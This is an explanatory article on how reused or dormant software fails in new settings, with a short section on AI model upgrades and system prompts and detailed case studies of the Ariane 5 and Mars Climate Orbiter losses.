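# Reused code, dormant features and broken interface assumptions in automated systems

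## How working software fails in a new setting

Software reuse means taking a component built for one system or purpose and using it in another. It saves a great deal of work, but a typical problem is that the component fails in its new setting even though nobody has changed it. Suppose a city bus has a function that stores the vehicle's speed, in kilometres per hour, in a field that holds whole numbers up to 255. No bus drives that fast, so the function gives correct results for ten years. Then an engineer copies it into the control software of a train that runs at 300 kilometres per hour. Because 300 does not fit in the field, the program either halts with an error or wraps past the maximum and stores 44, depending on the programming language.

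The function never gave a wrong answer on a bus, so it would be odd to call it faulty. But it was correct only within an operating envelope, the range of inputs and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. It also depended on an interface contract, the format, units, ranges, meaning and timing that two components must share to exchange data. The function's envelope ended at 255, and its contract used kilometres per hour. Quite possibly neither was written down, because they never mattered on a bus.

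### What nobody wrote down

Programmers can put part of a contract into the code itself. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) recommend that every reusable component carry a precondition, stating what its input must satisfy, and a postcondition, stating what the component guarantees in return. They conclude that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly." For the bus function, the precondition would be a speed no greater than 255. A test tool could check it at every call, and an engineer on the train project would see it on opening the file. The paper also explains that programmers leave out such checks because a program that checked for every impossible event would never do any useful processing. An engineer who has proved that a value cannot occur may reasonably skip the check, but the proof covers only the old vehicle.

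Assumptions about timing are harder to pin down in code than numerical limits. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an example in which two servers send each other a short "heartbeat" message every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives nothing for longer than that. If a programmer changes the interval to ten seconds, the message format stays the same, but every server still running the old version treats the updated servers as failed and closes its connections to them.

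Some assumptions are lost when the people who held them leave. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, describe how the spaceflight contractor United Space Alliance tried to use aircraft GPS units in spacecraft. The company expected a proven product to need little adaptation or testing, but the work took far more time and money than planned. Some design problems that never showed on flights of minutes or hours appeared on much longer space missions. The units' documentation gave equations but seldom the reasons behind them. Those reasons had been recorded in memos and internal letters, which were lost as people retired, offices were cleared out and companies were taken over.

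In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, which examines five accidents between 1996 and 1999, Leveson writes that the safe use of software in one environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". She thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software because its designers made their decisions for a different system. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because ten years on buses is decent evidence that the speed function works below 100, though not that it works at 300. A new vehicle also usually differs from the old one in ways that nobody has fully listed.

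### Three routes to failure

The bus function fails because its surroundings change while the code stays the same. Similarly, the software error behind the deaths caused by the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, also existed in the earlier Therac-20, where, as Leveson and Weiss note, it did no harm.

Code can also fail without being moved to a new system. Dormant code is code that can be called but does not run in normal operation, such as an abandoned feature or a routine for an emergency that has never happened. Programmers keep changing the system around it, and because nothing calls it, nobody notices when it becomes incompatible. A wrong setting or an unusual input may then trigger it years later, when the system is very different from the one it was written for.

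In other failures, each component may work as designed, and the fault lies in how they interact. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost during its descent to Mars, had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. Those sensors also gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the programmers did not account for it. In the most likely reconstruction, which Leveson describes, the software interpreted the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

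Real cases often combine these routes. The lander's software started running before the descent required it because its designers wanted to avoid sudden jumps in processor load. The ground team lost contact with SOHO, a Sun-observing spacecraft, for four months in 1998 after reworking its command procedures. Among several errors was a change to one procedure by someone who did not know that an automatic function had to be switched back on each time the team spun down a particular gyroscope, although that information had been circulated by email. The best-known cases are also mixtures. The Ariane 5 failure in 1996 involved a conversion carried over from Ariane 4, the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 involved a file written in one unit and read in another, and Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 involved a reused flag and a server that had not been updated.

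### Flags, upgrades and rollbacks

A feature flag is a setting that switches a piece of behaviour on or off without installing new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, gives the example of a program that contains both an old and a new tax calculation, and runs the new one when the flag is on and the old one when it is off. Teams like flags because they can ship unfinished work safely switched off. This makes flags a standard way of deliberately putting dormant code into live systems, and Hodgson acknowledges that the code is untested, describing it as "latent code which may never be turned on".

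Developers generally intend such flags to be temporary. Hodgson suggests a week or two for the kind that hides unfinished work. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) studied flags in two large open-source projects: Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for building software. In August 2025 Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, and both projects had added flags faster than they removed them. A flag is stale if it remains in the code after its purpose has ended, so age alone does not make it stale. Kubernetes developers retire flags in planned stages and may note beside a flag's definition the release in which they intend to remove it. But 1.33% of the flags in Kubernetes and 0.73% of those in GitLab had already lasted longer than any flag the developers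 had removed, and planning does not easily explain why they remain.

Upgrading a service that runs on hundreds of machines raises a separate difficulty. Operators can stop everything, upgrade and restart, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) call a full-stop upgrade in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. More often, operators keep the service available by using a rolling upgrade, in which the machines take turns. Old and new versions then run together for a time, a state called version skew. Some projects publish limits on it. Kubernetes' *Version Skew Policy* allows the program that manages each machine to be up to three minor versions older than the central server it reports to (1.33 alongside 1.36, for instance), but never newer.

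If the new version misbehaves, operators can attempt a rollback, returning the system to an earlier version. Switching off a feature flag is a lighter remedy. According to AWS guidance, it disables the feature without a rollback, so the new code stays installed. Neither remedy necessarily undoes what the software has already done. If a new version has begun to compress the files it saves, the old version cannot read them, and rolling back makes matters worse. Zhang and colleagues describe upgrades that damaged stored data so badly that restoring the old program could not easily repair it.

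### The same problems with AI models

Products built on AI language models can fail in the same ways. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn one text into another. Training adjusts the parameters until the output improves. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, from which other people can start. Fine-tuning means training a checkpoint further for a narrower purpose, such as answering legal questions. Because fine-tuning adjusts existing parameters instead of starting afresh, whoever does it is reusing a component, often with little knowledge of how its makers produced it.

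A system prompt is a set of written instructions that an application's maker places before the user's text, for instance telling the model to keep answers short or discuss only train tickets. Changing it doesn't require training the model, and an edit takes effect as soon as the application starts sending the new text. A system prompt therefore behaves much like a configuration setting, and a deleted instruction can come back just as an old setting can.

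Many companies send text over the internet to an upstream model, run by a provider, and build a downstream application around the replies. The provider documents the format of requests and replies, but the application may also come to rely on behaviour that the companies' agreement may not cover, such as how long answers tend to be, how the model lays out a list and which requests it declines. A replacement model can accept exactly the same requests and still differ in all of these. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with AI components in robots and similar systems, warns that after a careless upgrade the rest of the system may call the new version "under outdated assumptions". It also warns that an upgrade can raise the success rate on ordinary tasks while making unsafe behaviour more common, which an average score would record as progress.

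### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

Most automated tests run one version of a program in a familiar setting, along the paths its users normally take. The bus function would pass every test a bus manufacturer could sensibly write.

Tests are restricted to one version partly because of the tools. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard test framework for distributed systems (those spread over many machines) runs each test against a single version. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the database Cassandra that such a test cannot find. The test creates a table, inserts two rows, deletes the last column and requests the first row. On any single version, Cassandra returns that row. If the table dates from version 2.2 and the operators then upgrade to 3.0, the same request returns both rows. The two versions arrange tables differently on disk, and the code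 in 3.0 that read the old arrangement could lose its place when a row with a deleted last column ended exactly at the edge of a storage block.

In the 123 upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers had caught only 37% of the bugs before release. The study also found that more than 70% of the failures would have appeared if someone had run the projects' existing test workloads across an upgrade between the right two versions. Han and colleagues report, however, that the testing tool Zhang's group built on this idea triggers only a third of the failures in the study. Hindsight may largely explain the difference. Leveson cautions that although it is always easy after an accident to find a test that would have exposed the error, it is usually hard to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand.

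A team may test an upgrade under conditions that differ from those in production. AWS describes a test environment with one server for each service, where every upgrade replaced the old version in a single step. Old and new versions never ran together there, so the errors appeared only in production. Spacecraft engineers have a rule against this, which Leveson gives as "fly what you test and test what you fly", and she finds breaches of it in all five accidents she studied. Before the 1999 launch that left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, engineers tested the rocket's software with default values for a filter instead of the actual values, one of which was wrong. The test equipment could have used the actual values, but staff who knew that had left during corporate mergers. The satellite's manufacturer had decided that the filtering was unnecessary, but the project kept it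 for "consistency".

Code that seldom runs gets the least testing. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2014) summarises a study of distributed systems, which found that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures it examined. Error-handling code runs only when something else has gone wrong, so an ordinary test, in which everything works, never reaches it.

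Each feature flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so 155 flags produce a 47-digit number of them. Hodgson argues that this is less alarming than it seems because most flags do not affect one another. He advises teams to test the configuration they expect to go live, then test it again with the newly released flags off. Some teams also run tests with every flag on. Hodgson's advice is sensible for flags that somebody is about to change, but a flag that has been off for years and that nobody plans to touch stays off in both of the tests he recommends.

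## Ariane 5, 1996: a conversion carried over from Ariane 4

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked, tried to store a number in a field too small for it. The rocket was carrying four Cluster scientific satellites, none of which survived in working order. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about $370 million, while Jézéquel and Meyer cite press reports of half a billion.

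The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent Inquiry Board under Jacques-Louis Lions. Searchers recovered both of the rocket's guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, investigators read out their memories, and a simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), this evidence established the technical chain of events beyond reasonable doubt. Computer scientists still argued about which of those events should be called the cause.

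### From an oversized number to a lost rocket

An inertial reference system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 had two, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby. The rocket's main computer used data from the active unit to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles, and could switch to the standby if the active unit failed.

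Before launch, each unit's alignment function finds the vertical and north from gravity and the Earth's rotation, assuming that the rocket is standing still in a known place. One of its results, the horizontal bias (BH), indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. These results are meaningless in flight because the function treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

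The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns, which cover the whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767. A protected conversion checks the number first and, if it is too large, does something safe such as storing 32,767 instead. An unprotected conversion skips this check. On Ariane 5, the unprotected conversion of BH raised an exception, a signal that the processor could not complete an instruction. If the number had wrapped round to a wrong value instead, the rocket would probably have flown on, since nothing needed BH after lift-off.

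Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition, about 30 seconds after lift-off, BH exceeded the limit in the standby unit. As its specification required, the unit reported a failure, stored a record of it and shut down its processor. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later.

The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. It kept reading the output of the active unit, which contained a diagnostic bit pattern, and interpreted it as flight data. The false data indicated that the rocket was pointing the wrong way. To correct this, the computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then that of the main engine, to their extreme positions. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. The self-destruct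 system then destroyed the rocket, as designed. The alignment function would have stopped by itself 47 seconds after ignition, about ten seconds after it disabled the units.

The main computer read the inertial unit's diagnostic pattern as flight data, a breach of the interface contract between them. Le Lann suggests that the computer should have had separate tasks for flight data and error messages, so that it could not confuse them. He concedes that this would not have saved the rocket, which had already lost all attitude information.

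### A function that Ariane 5 did not need

The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before the planned ignition. Five seconds before ignition, the launcher began certain operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two moments, they avoided that reset, but realigning the units normally took 45 minutes or more, so they might still miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore left the alignment function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

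Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and no such requirement. The project kept the function for "commonality", and Lions presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Such caution is sensible because any edit can introduce an error, but here it preserved a function that could only do harm in flight. The Board also doubted that alignment should have continued after lift-off even on Ariane 4.

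This code ran on every flight, so it was not dormant, and the engineers could cite a long record of success. But all of those flights had followed an Ariane 4 trajectory.

### Why the conversion had no check

Checks take processor time, and the project had set a target of 80% for the maximum load on the inertial unit's computer. Engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause this kind of conversion error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The source code didn't explain the decision, and the volume of other documents effectively hid it from outside reviewers.

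Jézéquel and Meyer defend the engineers on this point because they regard the analysis as a proof that held for Ariane 4. The Board's findings support only part of that defence. BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. It also concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH could take once the function ran after lift-off. The engineers' conclusion was therefore correct for Ariane 4 but unproven. A proof would have had to include the trajectory, and anyone who reread it for Ariane 5 would have seen what to check.

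### Why no test found it

The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 would demand. It did not test the unit with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. Engineers could have run such a test by turning the unit on a moving table while feeding simulated accelerometer signals into its electronics, since a bench cannot reproduce a launcher's acceleration. Lions states that this test would have exposed the failure.

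Later testing offered another opportunity to find the error. At a simulation facility, engineers ran many closed-loop tests of complete flights, in which the computer's steering commands changed the simulated rocket's motion, and that motion changed the sensor readings. The tests used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units, with simulated signals in place of their sensors' output, but reversed that decision in 1992.

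The project gave four reasons for using a model in the simulation instead of the real units. It considered the units fully qualified by their own tests. The electronics that would generate the artificial signals were not precise enough to test navigation accurately. The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them even harder to connect. Engineers also wanted to simulate failures of the units, which required a model.

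The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy, which engineers could check by other means, to find out whether the real unit worked as part of the whole system. A simulator can safely replace a component only if earlier tests have covered what the simulator leaves out. The equipment tests had run the real software without the new trajectory, and the system tests added the trajectory but replaced that software with a simulator. Some other tests did connect the real units to the main computer, but apparently only to check the electrical connections and basic communication.

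Reviewers might have found those gaps in the project's reviews, which involved all the major partners. Lions notes that the reviews successfully dealt with thousands of potential problems and that an error of this type is hard to spot. But the reviewers did not fully analyse the software's limits, realise that the tests were inadequate to reveal them, or consider what might happen if the alignment function ran in flight.

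### Two identical units, one design error

A second unit protects against random hardware faults because these rarely affect both units at once. If such a fault disables each unit on one flight in a thousand, and the faults are independent, both units fail on only one flight in a million. But two units that run the same software and sense the same motion perform the same calculation. If an oversized number stops one, it will almost certainly stop the other, so the second unit adds almost no protection against this kind of design error.

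More identical computers would not have helped. Le Lann points out that some systems use three or four computers, and that outvoting *f* faulty units requires more than 2*f* units in total. Voting fails when a shared design error makes all the units faulty together. He concludes that designers must either prove the design correct or use units of different designs. Different designs would not have guaranteed safety here either, because two teams working from a specification without the Ariane 5 trajectory could easily have made the same assumption about BH.

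The shutdown rule made matters worse by switching off two healthy units. It suited hardware faults, since a broken processor should stop and let the backup take over. A unit could not be restarted in flight because its attitude would be too difficult to recalculate. The Lions report traces the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures and treating software as correct until shown to be at fault.

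The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, objects that the Board did not explain how to calculate those estimates, and that such a scheme might hide real hardware faults. This concern is fair for exceptions in general, but this one had an easier remedy, since stopping only the alignment function should have left the attitude calculation running.

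### Contract, test or system engineering

Jézéquel and Meyer attribute the failure to the way the project specified a reused component. They argue that the conversion routine should have carried a precondition, which they write in Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed:

`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" concludes that an explicit precondition would probably have prevented the crash. An automatic check of the precondition might have caught the error during testing, although the limit on processor load would probably have ruled out leaving the check on in flight. The paper places more weight on the precondition as documentation, because a competent quality team would have compared every call with it and noticed that Ariane 5 did not comply.

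Leaving the precondition check on might not have helped. Jézéquel and Meyer write that nothing caught the exception, so it crashed the onboard computers. The Board, however, found that the inertial units had detected the exception and shut down as specified, while the main computer kept running and steered by false data. The specification required a shutdown after any exception. A violated precondition in Eiffel also raises an exception, so under the same specification the check would have shut down both units, as the failed conversion did.

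Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, doubts the argument about documentation as well. He argues that the precondition would have worked only if a programmer had written it correctly and reviewers with the right expertise had read the code, picked out that line among many others and known what values to expect on Ariane 5. The published precondition has no lower limit, so a value of -40,000 would satisfy it and still not fit into 16 bits. The web version of the article, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), *Put it in the contract*, describes the target as an unsigned integer, whose range would be 0 to 65,535. A precondition based on that description would have allowed 40,000, which is too large for the real field. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that people can get a contract wrong even when they know what went wrong in flight.

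Garlington's most serious objection is that the unit's developers did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory, so they could not have checked even a perfect precondition against it. The Board's findings support this objection and his claim that an integrated test could have revealed the fault without any contract. The fault occurred on a normal flight with no earlier failure, and caused a complete shutdown that no tester would have missed.

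However, the Board's report gives some support to the idea of a contract. Lions criticises the unit's specification for listing no operating restrictions, and says that declaring them would have helped to identify the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A written limit would have been useful to the engineers responsible for the whole rocket, who did have the trajectory. Whether those engineers read the limit seems more important than whether it appeared in the code or in a separate document.

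The two sides later moved somewhat closer. In an exchange that Garlington (1997) posted as *Rebuttal to Ariane paper*, Jézéquel accepted that design by contract is not enough by itself. Meyer (1997), in *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper*, denied having claimed that it was the only method that could have found the flaw. He had not, although "probably yes" is still a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

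Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, argues that the fault lay in system engineering, the work of turning the needs of the whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts, and not in the software. He points out that the range of BH depends on the physics of the rocket's flight, so a programmer cannot guess it from an incomplete specification. If the same conversion had been built as a hardware circuit with equally little room for the result, he argues, the rocket would have crashed in the same way, and calling that a hardware design error would be just as misleading.

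The agreement to omit the trajectory fits this diagnosis well. Le Lann is less fair when he accuses the Board of directing its conclusions at software engineering. The Board's formal statement of the cause does refer to "specification and design errors in the software", but the Board also criticised the reviews, the system tests and the way the partners worked together. Le Lann also states that the main computer used BH to command the nozzles. In the Board's account, BH was an internal result of the alignment function, and the nozzles moved because the computer misread diagnostic data.

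Le Lann goes further in a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, and names a single root cause, which is that the alignment function was still running after lift-off. Only someone who knew Ariane 5's design could have known that it was unnecessary then. The "Ariane 4.5" of the title is an imaginary rocket that combines Ariane 5's hardware with Ariane 4's need for alignment in flight. The research group RVS calls his argument "compelling" in *The Ariane 5 Failure*. The argument shows that one decision by a system engineer would have prevented the crash, but so would several others, such as putting the trajectory in the specification. Switching off the alignment function would also have left in place the rule that any software exception shut down a unit in flight. Le Lann himself had listed ten separate faults in an earlier paper.

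In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collects the explanations favoured by programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, and accepts all of them. He adds that the project failed to revisit a risk. Leaving BH unprotected was a reasonable way to save processor time on Ariane 4, but it became a mistake when the requirements changed. This seems the most useful diagnosis for anyone reusing a component, because it identifies when someone could have acted. Adopting the unit for Ariane 5 was a reason to reopen the decision, and doing so would have required knowing both the old reasoning and the new trajectory.

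### What the Board recommended

The Board made fourteen recommendations. It advised switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It said that sensors should never stop sending their best available data and that, where possible, an exception should affect only the task in which it occurs. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and running complete closed-loop simulations before every mission with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

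The Board also asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, and to check each one against the restrictions on that equipment's use. It recommended giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself. It said reviews should include people from outside the project and should examine the substance of an argument, not merely confirm that someone has carried out a check. Safety standards also have formal rules about the assumptions behind previously developed software.

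ESA turned the recommendations into a plan of more than 40 actions, which de Dalmau and Gigou describe in *Ariane-5*. Engineers changed the inertial unit so that alignment ended at lift-off and an exception no longer shut down the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the unit would hold its last valid values. They also adapted the simulation facility to run tests with a real unit's processor. Until then the programme had treated the software inside a piece of equipment as part of the hardware and studied it in less detail. The company responsible for the overall design now had to approve that software's specifications and take part in its reviews.

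The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997, sixteen months after the first. FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reports that the rocket's first-stage engine shut down slightly early. Le Lann notes that the alignment function did not run after lift-off on that flight or the next.

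## Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: one file, two units

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units for the same number. One wrote the impulse from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds, and the other read it as newton-seconds. The orbiter, launched on 11 December 1998, was meant to study the Martian weather and relay radio signals for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive ten weeks after it. It reached Mars about 170 kilometres too low and entered the atmosphere, where it was either destroyed or passed through into an orbit around the Sun.

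Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and monitored and commanded it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and did the navigation. Lockheed Martin sent JPL the thruster data in a file. Most of what follows comes from NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), which a board under Arthur Stephenson completed seven weeks after the loss.

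### From a thruster firing to a wrong trajectory

The orbiter held its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning faster the other way. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft tended to rotate it, and the wheels gradually sped up to counteract this. Before they reached their limit, thrusters fired to hold the spacecraft steady while the wheels slowed down, a procedure called angular momentum desaturation. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so the navigators had to include it in their calculations.

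After a thruster firing, the spacecraft sent data to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") processed the data and wrote the results to a file. The file included each thruster's impulse bit, which is the impulse (force multiplied by time) delivered by a single pulse. The interface specification required this value in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-seconds. JPL's navigation software followed the specification and read the value as newton-seconds.

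A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. Suppose a firing delivers an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds. SM_FORCES writes 10, the navigation software reads this as 10 newton-seconds, and the calculated trajectory includes less than a quarter of the real push. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in speed. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so its speed changes by about 7.1 centimetres per second, while the navigators' calculation allows for 1.6. Uncorrected, the difference would move the spacecraft nearly five kilometres further from its calculated position each day.

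The software on board the orbiter did the same calculation in metric units and got it right. Only the ground program was wrong.

### Why a small error grew

The firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter had a single solar array, 5.5 metres long, on one side of its body. Sunlight pushed harder on that side, which tended to turn the spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter that the same navigators were flying, had arrays on both sides, so the pushes largely balanced.

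To offset this imbalance, the designers had planned to flip the orbiter 180 degrees every day, so that one day's sunlight would undo the previous day's rotation. Systems engineers later decided this "barbecue" mode was unnecessary and dropped it, but nobody told the navigation team. The decision may have been reasonable for the wheels, since the thrusters could slow them as often as necessary, but it made the trajectory depend much more on the numbers in the file.

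A rough calculation suggests that if the firings had been the same size but 10 to 14 times less frequent, the unit error might have lowered the orbiter's arrival altitude by only 12 to 17 kilometres instead of about 170. The orbiter would probably have survived, and perhaps nobody would have found the mistake.

### The last eight days

On 15 September the orbiter made its fourth planned course correction. The navigators expected it to pass 226 kilometres above the surface of Mars at its closest approach, soon after the engine burn to enter orbit. Over the following week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. In the last 24 hours Mars's gravity began to bend the path strongly, which gave them better information. About an hour before the burn, they calculated that the altitude could be as low as 110 kilometres. Engineers considered 80 kilometres the lowest altitude the spacecraft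 could survive.

The mission plan held a fifth course correction in reserve. The team discussed it shortly before the burn but did not use it. They had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send the commands and check the result. A different orbit might also have delayed the orbiter past the date when the lander needed its relay. The latest estimate still left a margin of 30 kilometres, but the estimates had dropped by 116 kilometres in eight days, so there was little reason to trust that margin.

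The main engine started on time. The orbiter's signal disappeared as it passed behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never returned. On 27 September the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the thruster data, and by 29 September the teams had found the factor of 4.45. The navigators repeated their calculations with corrected values and got a closest approach of 57 kilometres.

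### Why the evidence did not lead to the error

The two teams found the mistake in two days once they looked at it together, but signs of it had been available since April. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because they contained format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, Lockheed Martin sent an e-mail whenever a firing was taking place, and the navigators estimated its effect themselves. Within a week of receiving usable files, they could see that the figures understated the effect of the firings.

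The file problems also weakened the testing. Leveson, drawing on the developers' account, reports that the team cut testing short as it rushed to get the ground software working after launch. The team checked that the repaired file could move across the file server, but not that the file's format was correct.

The navigators tracked the orbiter mainly through the Doppler effect, the shift in a radio signal's frequency when its source moves towards or away from the receiver. Sideways movement produces almost no shift. If a thruster pushes at 80 degrees to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, only about a sixth of the change in velocity is along that line. Most of the thrust from the orbiter's firings was perpendicular to this line, so tracking could not reveal most of the error. The thrust was also mainly perpendicular to the flight path, and the part the navigators underestimated brought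 the orbiter closer to Mars.

Tracking still gave some warning. As the orbiter approached, the navigators calculated its path from Doppler data, from distance measurements, and from both together. The Doppler-only results consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody established why. NASA (2000), in the board's second report, adds that relying on Earth-based tracking of a single spacecraft to enter orbit was itself risky, because the effects of small unobserved forces could build up over a long journey. NASA planned to track the Mars Polar Lander together with a spacecraft already at Mars, but that method was not ready when the orbiter arrived.

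The navigators were already receiving the best evidence of the error. After each firing, the orbiter calculated its change in velocity in the correct units and sent the result to Earth. The navigation team did not know this until long after launch. If anyone had compared the two sets of figures early in the flight, the ratio would have been close to 4.45, which many engineers would recognise as the conversion from pounds to newtons.

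JPL's formal procedure for such discrepancies was the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, which required someone to follow a problem until it was resolved. The navigators used e-mail instead, and some members of the project did not know what the formal reports were for. The navigation team was small and new to the spacecraft, having joined shortly before launch and attended neither of the main design reviews. It was supporting three missions at once, with one navigator dedicated to the orbiter and working with the team's leader.

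It is less clear who should have acted on the navigators' worries. NASA's board found that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to management. An essay in The Space Review blames managers, who it says refused to respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". Both may be right, since people who expect to be asked for proof are less likely to formally report a doubt. But requiring proof made little sense here, because tracking could not measure most of the error and an unexplained discrepancy was already a good reason to investigate.

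### What came from Mars Global Surveyor

The investigation board linked the loss to reuse in a limited way. It suggested that the navigators had assumed the orbiter inherited much of its hardware and software from Mars Global Surveyor, and that this assumption may have contributed to the poor communication between the teams. As a result, the navigators apparently learned too little about the new spacecraft, which would help explain why they did not expect so many firings or know about the velocity figures that the orbiter sent. They carried over their experience of flying a different spacecraft, but the board did not say that this experience caused the error in SM_FORCES.

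A later account does trace that error to reused code. Euler, Jolly and Curtis, who were involved in the mission, published it in 2001, and Leveson quotes its central passage. They say the developers started from Mars Global Surveyor's software. The new orbiter's thrusters came from the same manufacturer but were a different size, so the developers replaced the old thruster equation with one that the manufacturer supplied in English units. The old equation had correctly included the factor of 4.45, but it was buried there without a clear comment. The developers did not recognise it, so they did not include it with the new equation.

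If this is right, the failure differs from Ariane 5's. The Ariane engineers left a reused component alone when its surroundings had changed. The orbiter's developers changed a reused component and unknowingly removed a conversion it performed. They needed to know what the old equation did before replacing it, and a warning against using old code unchanged would not have helped them.

The account is plausible but not firmly established. It is technically specific, comes from people in a position to know, and includes details that reflect badly on the project. The specification required metric units, and the testers' hand-calculated reference values agreed with the program's output because both contained the same mistake. Technical managers had accepted the argument that the software was "just like MGS" (Mars Global Surveyor) without looking into the details. However, those involved had an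 interest in presenting the mistake as an understandable accident, and the board did not make the same finding. It attributed the missing conversion to an inexperienced team with too little training. The two explanations are compatible, because an inexperienced programmer is more likely to miss an uncommented factor.

JPL probably did specify the units, although Leveson mentions a claim by James Oberg, in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that it never had. The board and the developers both say that the specification required metric units. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996), the corresponding document for Mars Global Surveyor, gives "Newton seconds" as the unit for each of twelve thrusters. The first version of that document dates from 1991, two years before NASA began the programme that included Mars Global Surveyor, so the file format was probably older than either spacecraft.

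### One root cause, or a failure of checks

The investigation board named a single root cause, the failure to use metric units in SM_FORCES. It followed a NASA definition of a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain of events that somebody could have controlled systematically. Under this definition, the root cause tends to be the original mistake rather than a later failure to catch it. The board listed the later failures, such as inadequate testing and poor communication, among eight contributing causes.

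In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), published a week after the loss, Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that people sometimes make errors and that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering and checks to detect it. In the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Carl Pilcher, NASA's director of solar system exploration, also blamed a systematic failure to correct a mistake, and said it was not a failure of Lockheed Martin. Weiler's statement is harder to dismiss as an excuse because he was criticising his own agency, while Pilcher had a contractor to defend.

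The two views are closer than they first appear. The board also wrote that mistakes occur on every spacecraft project and that the project's processes should have caught this one. In its second report, it said that a stricter definition of mission-critical software might have led to the review SM_FORCES needed. According to the developers' account, their team gave SM_FORCES less attention than the onboard software because they did not recognise its importance.

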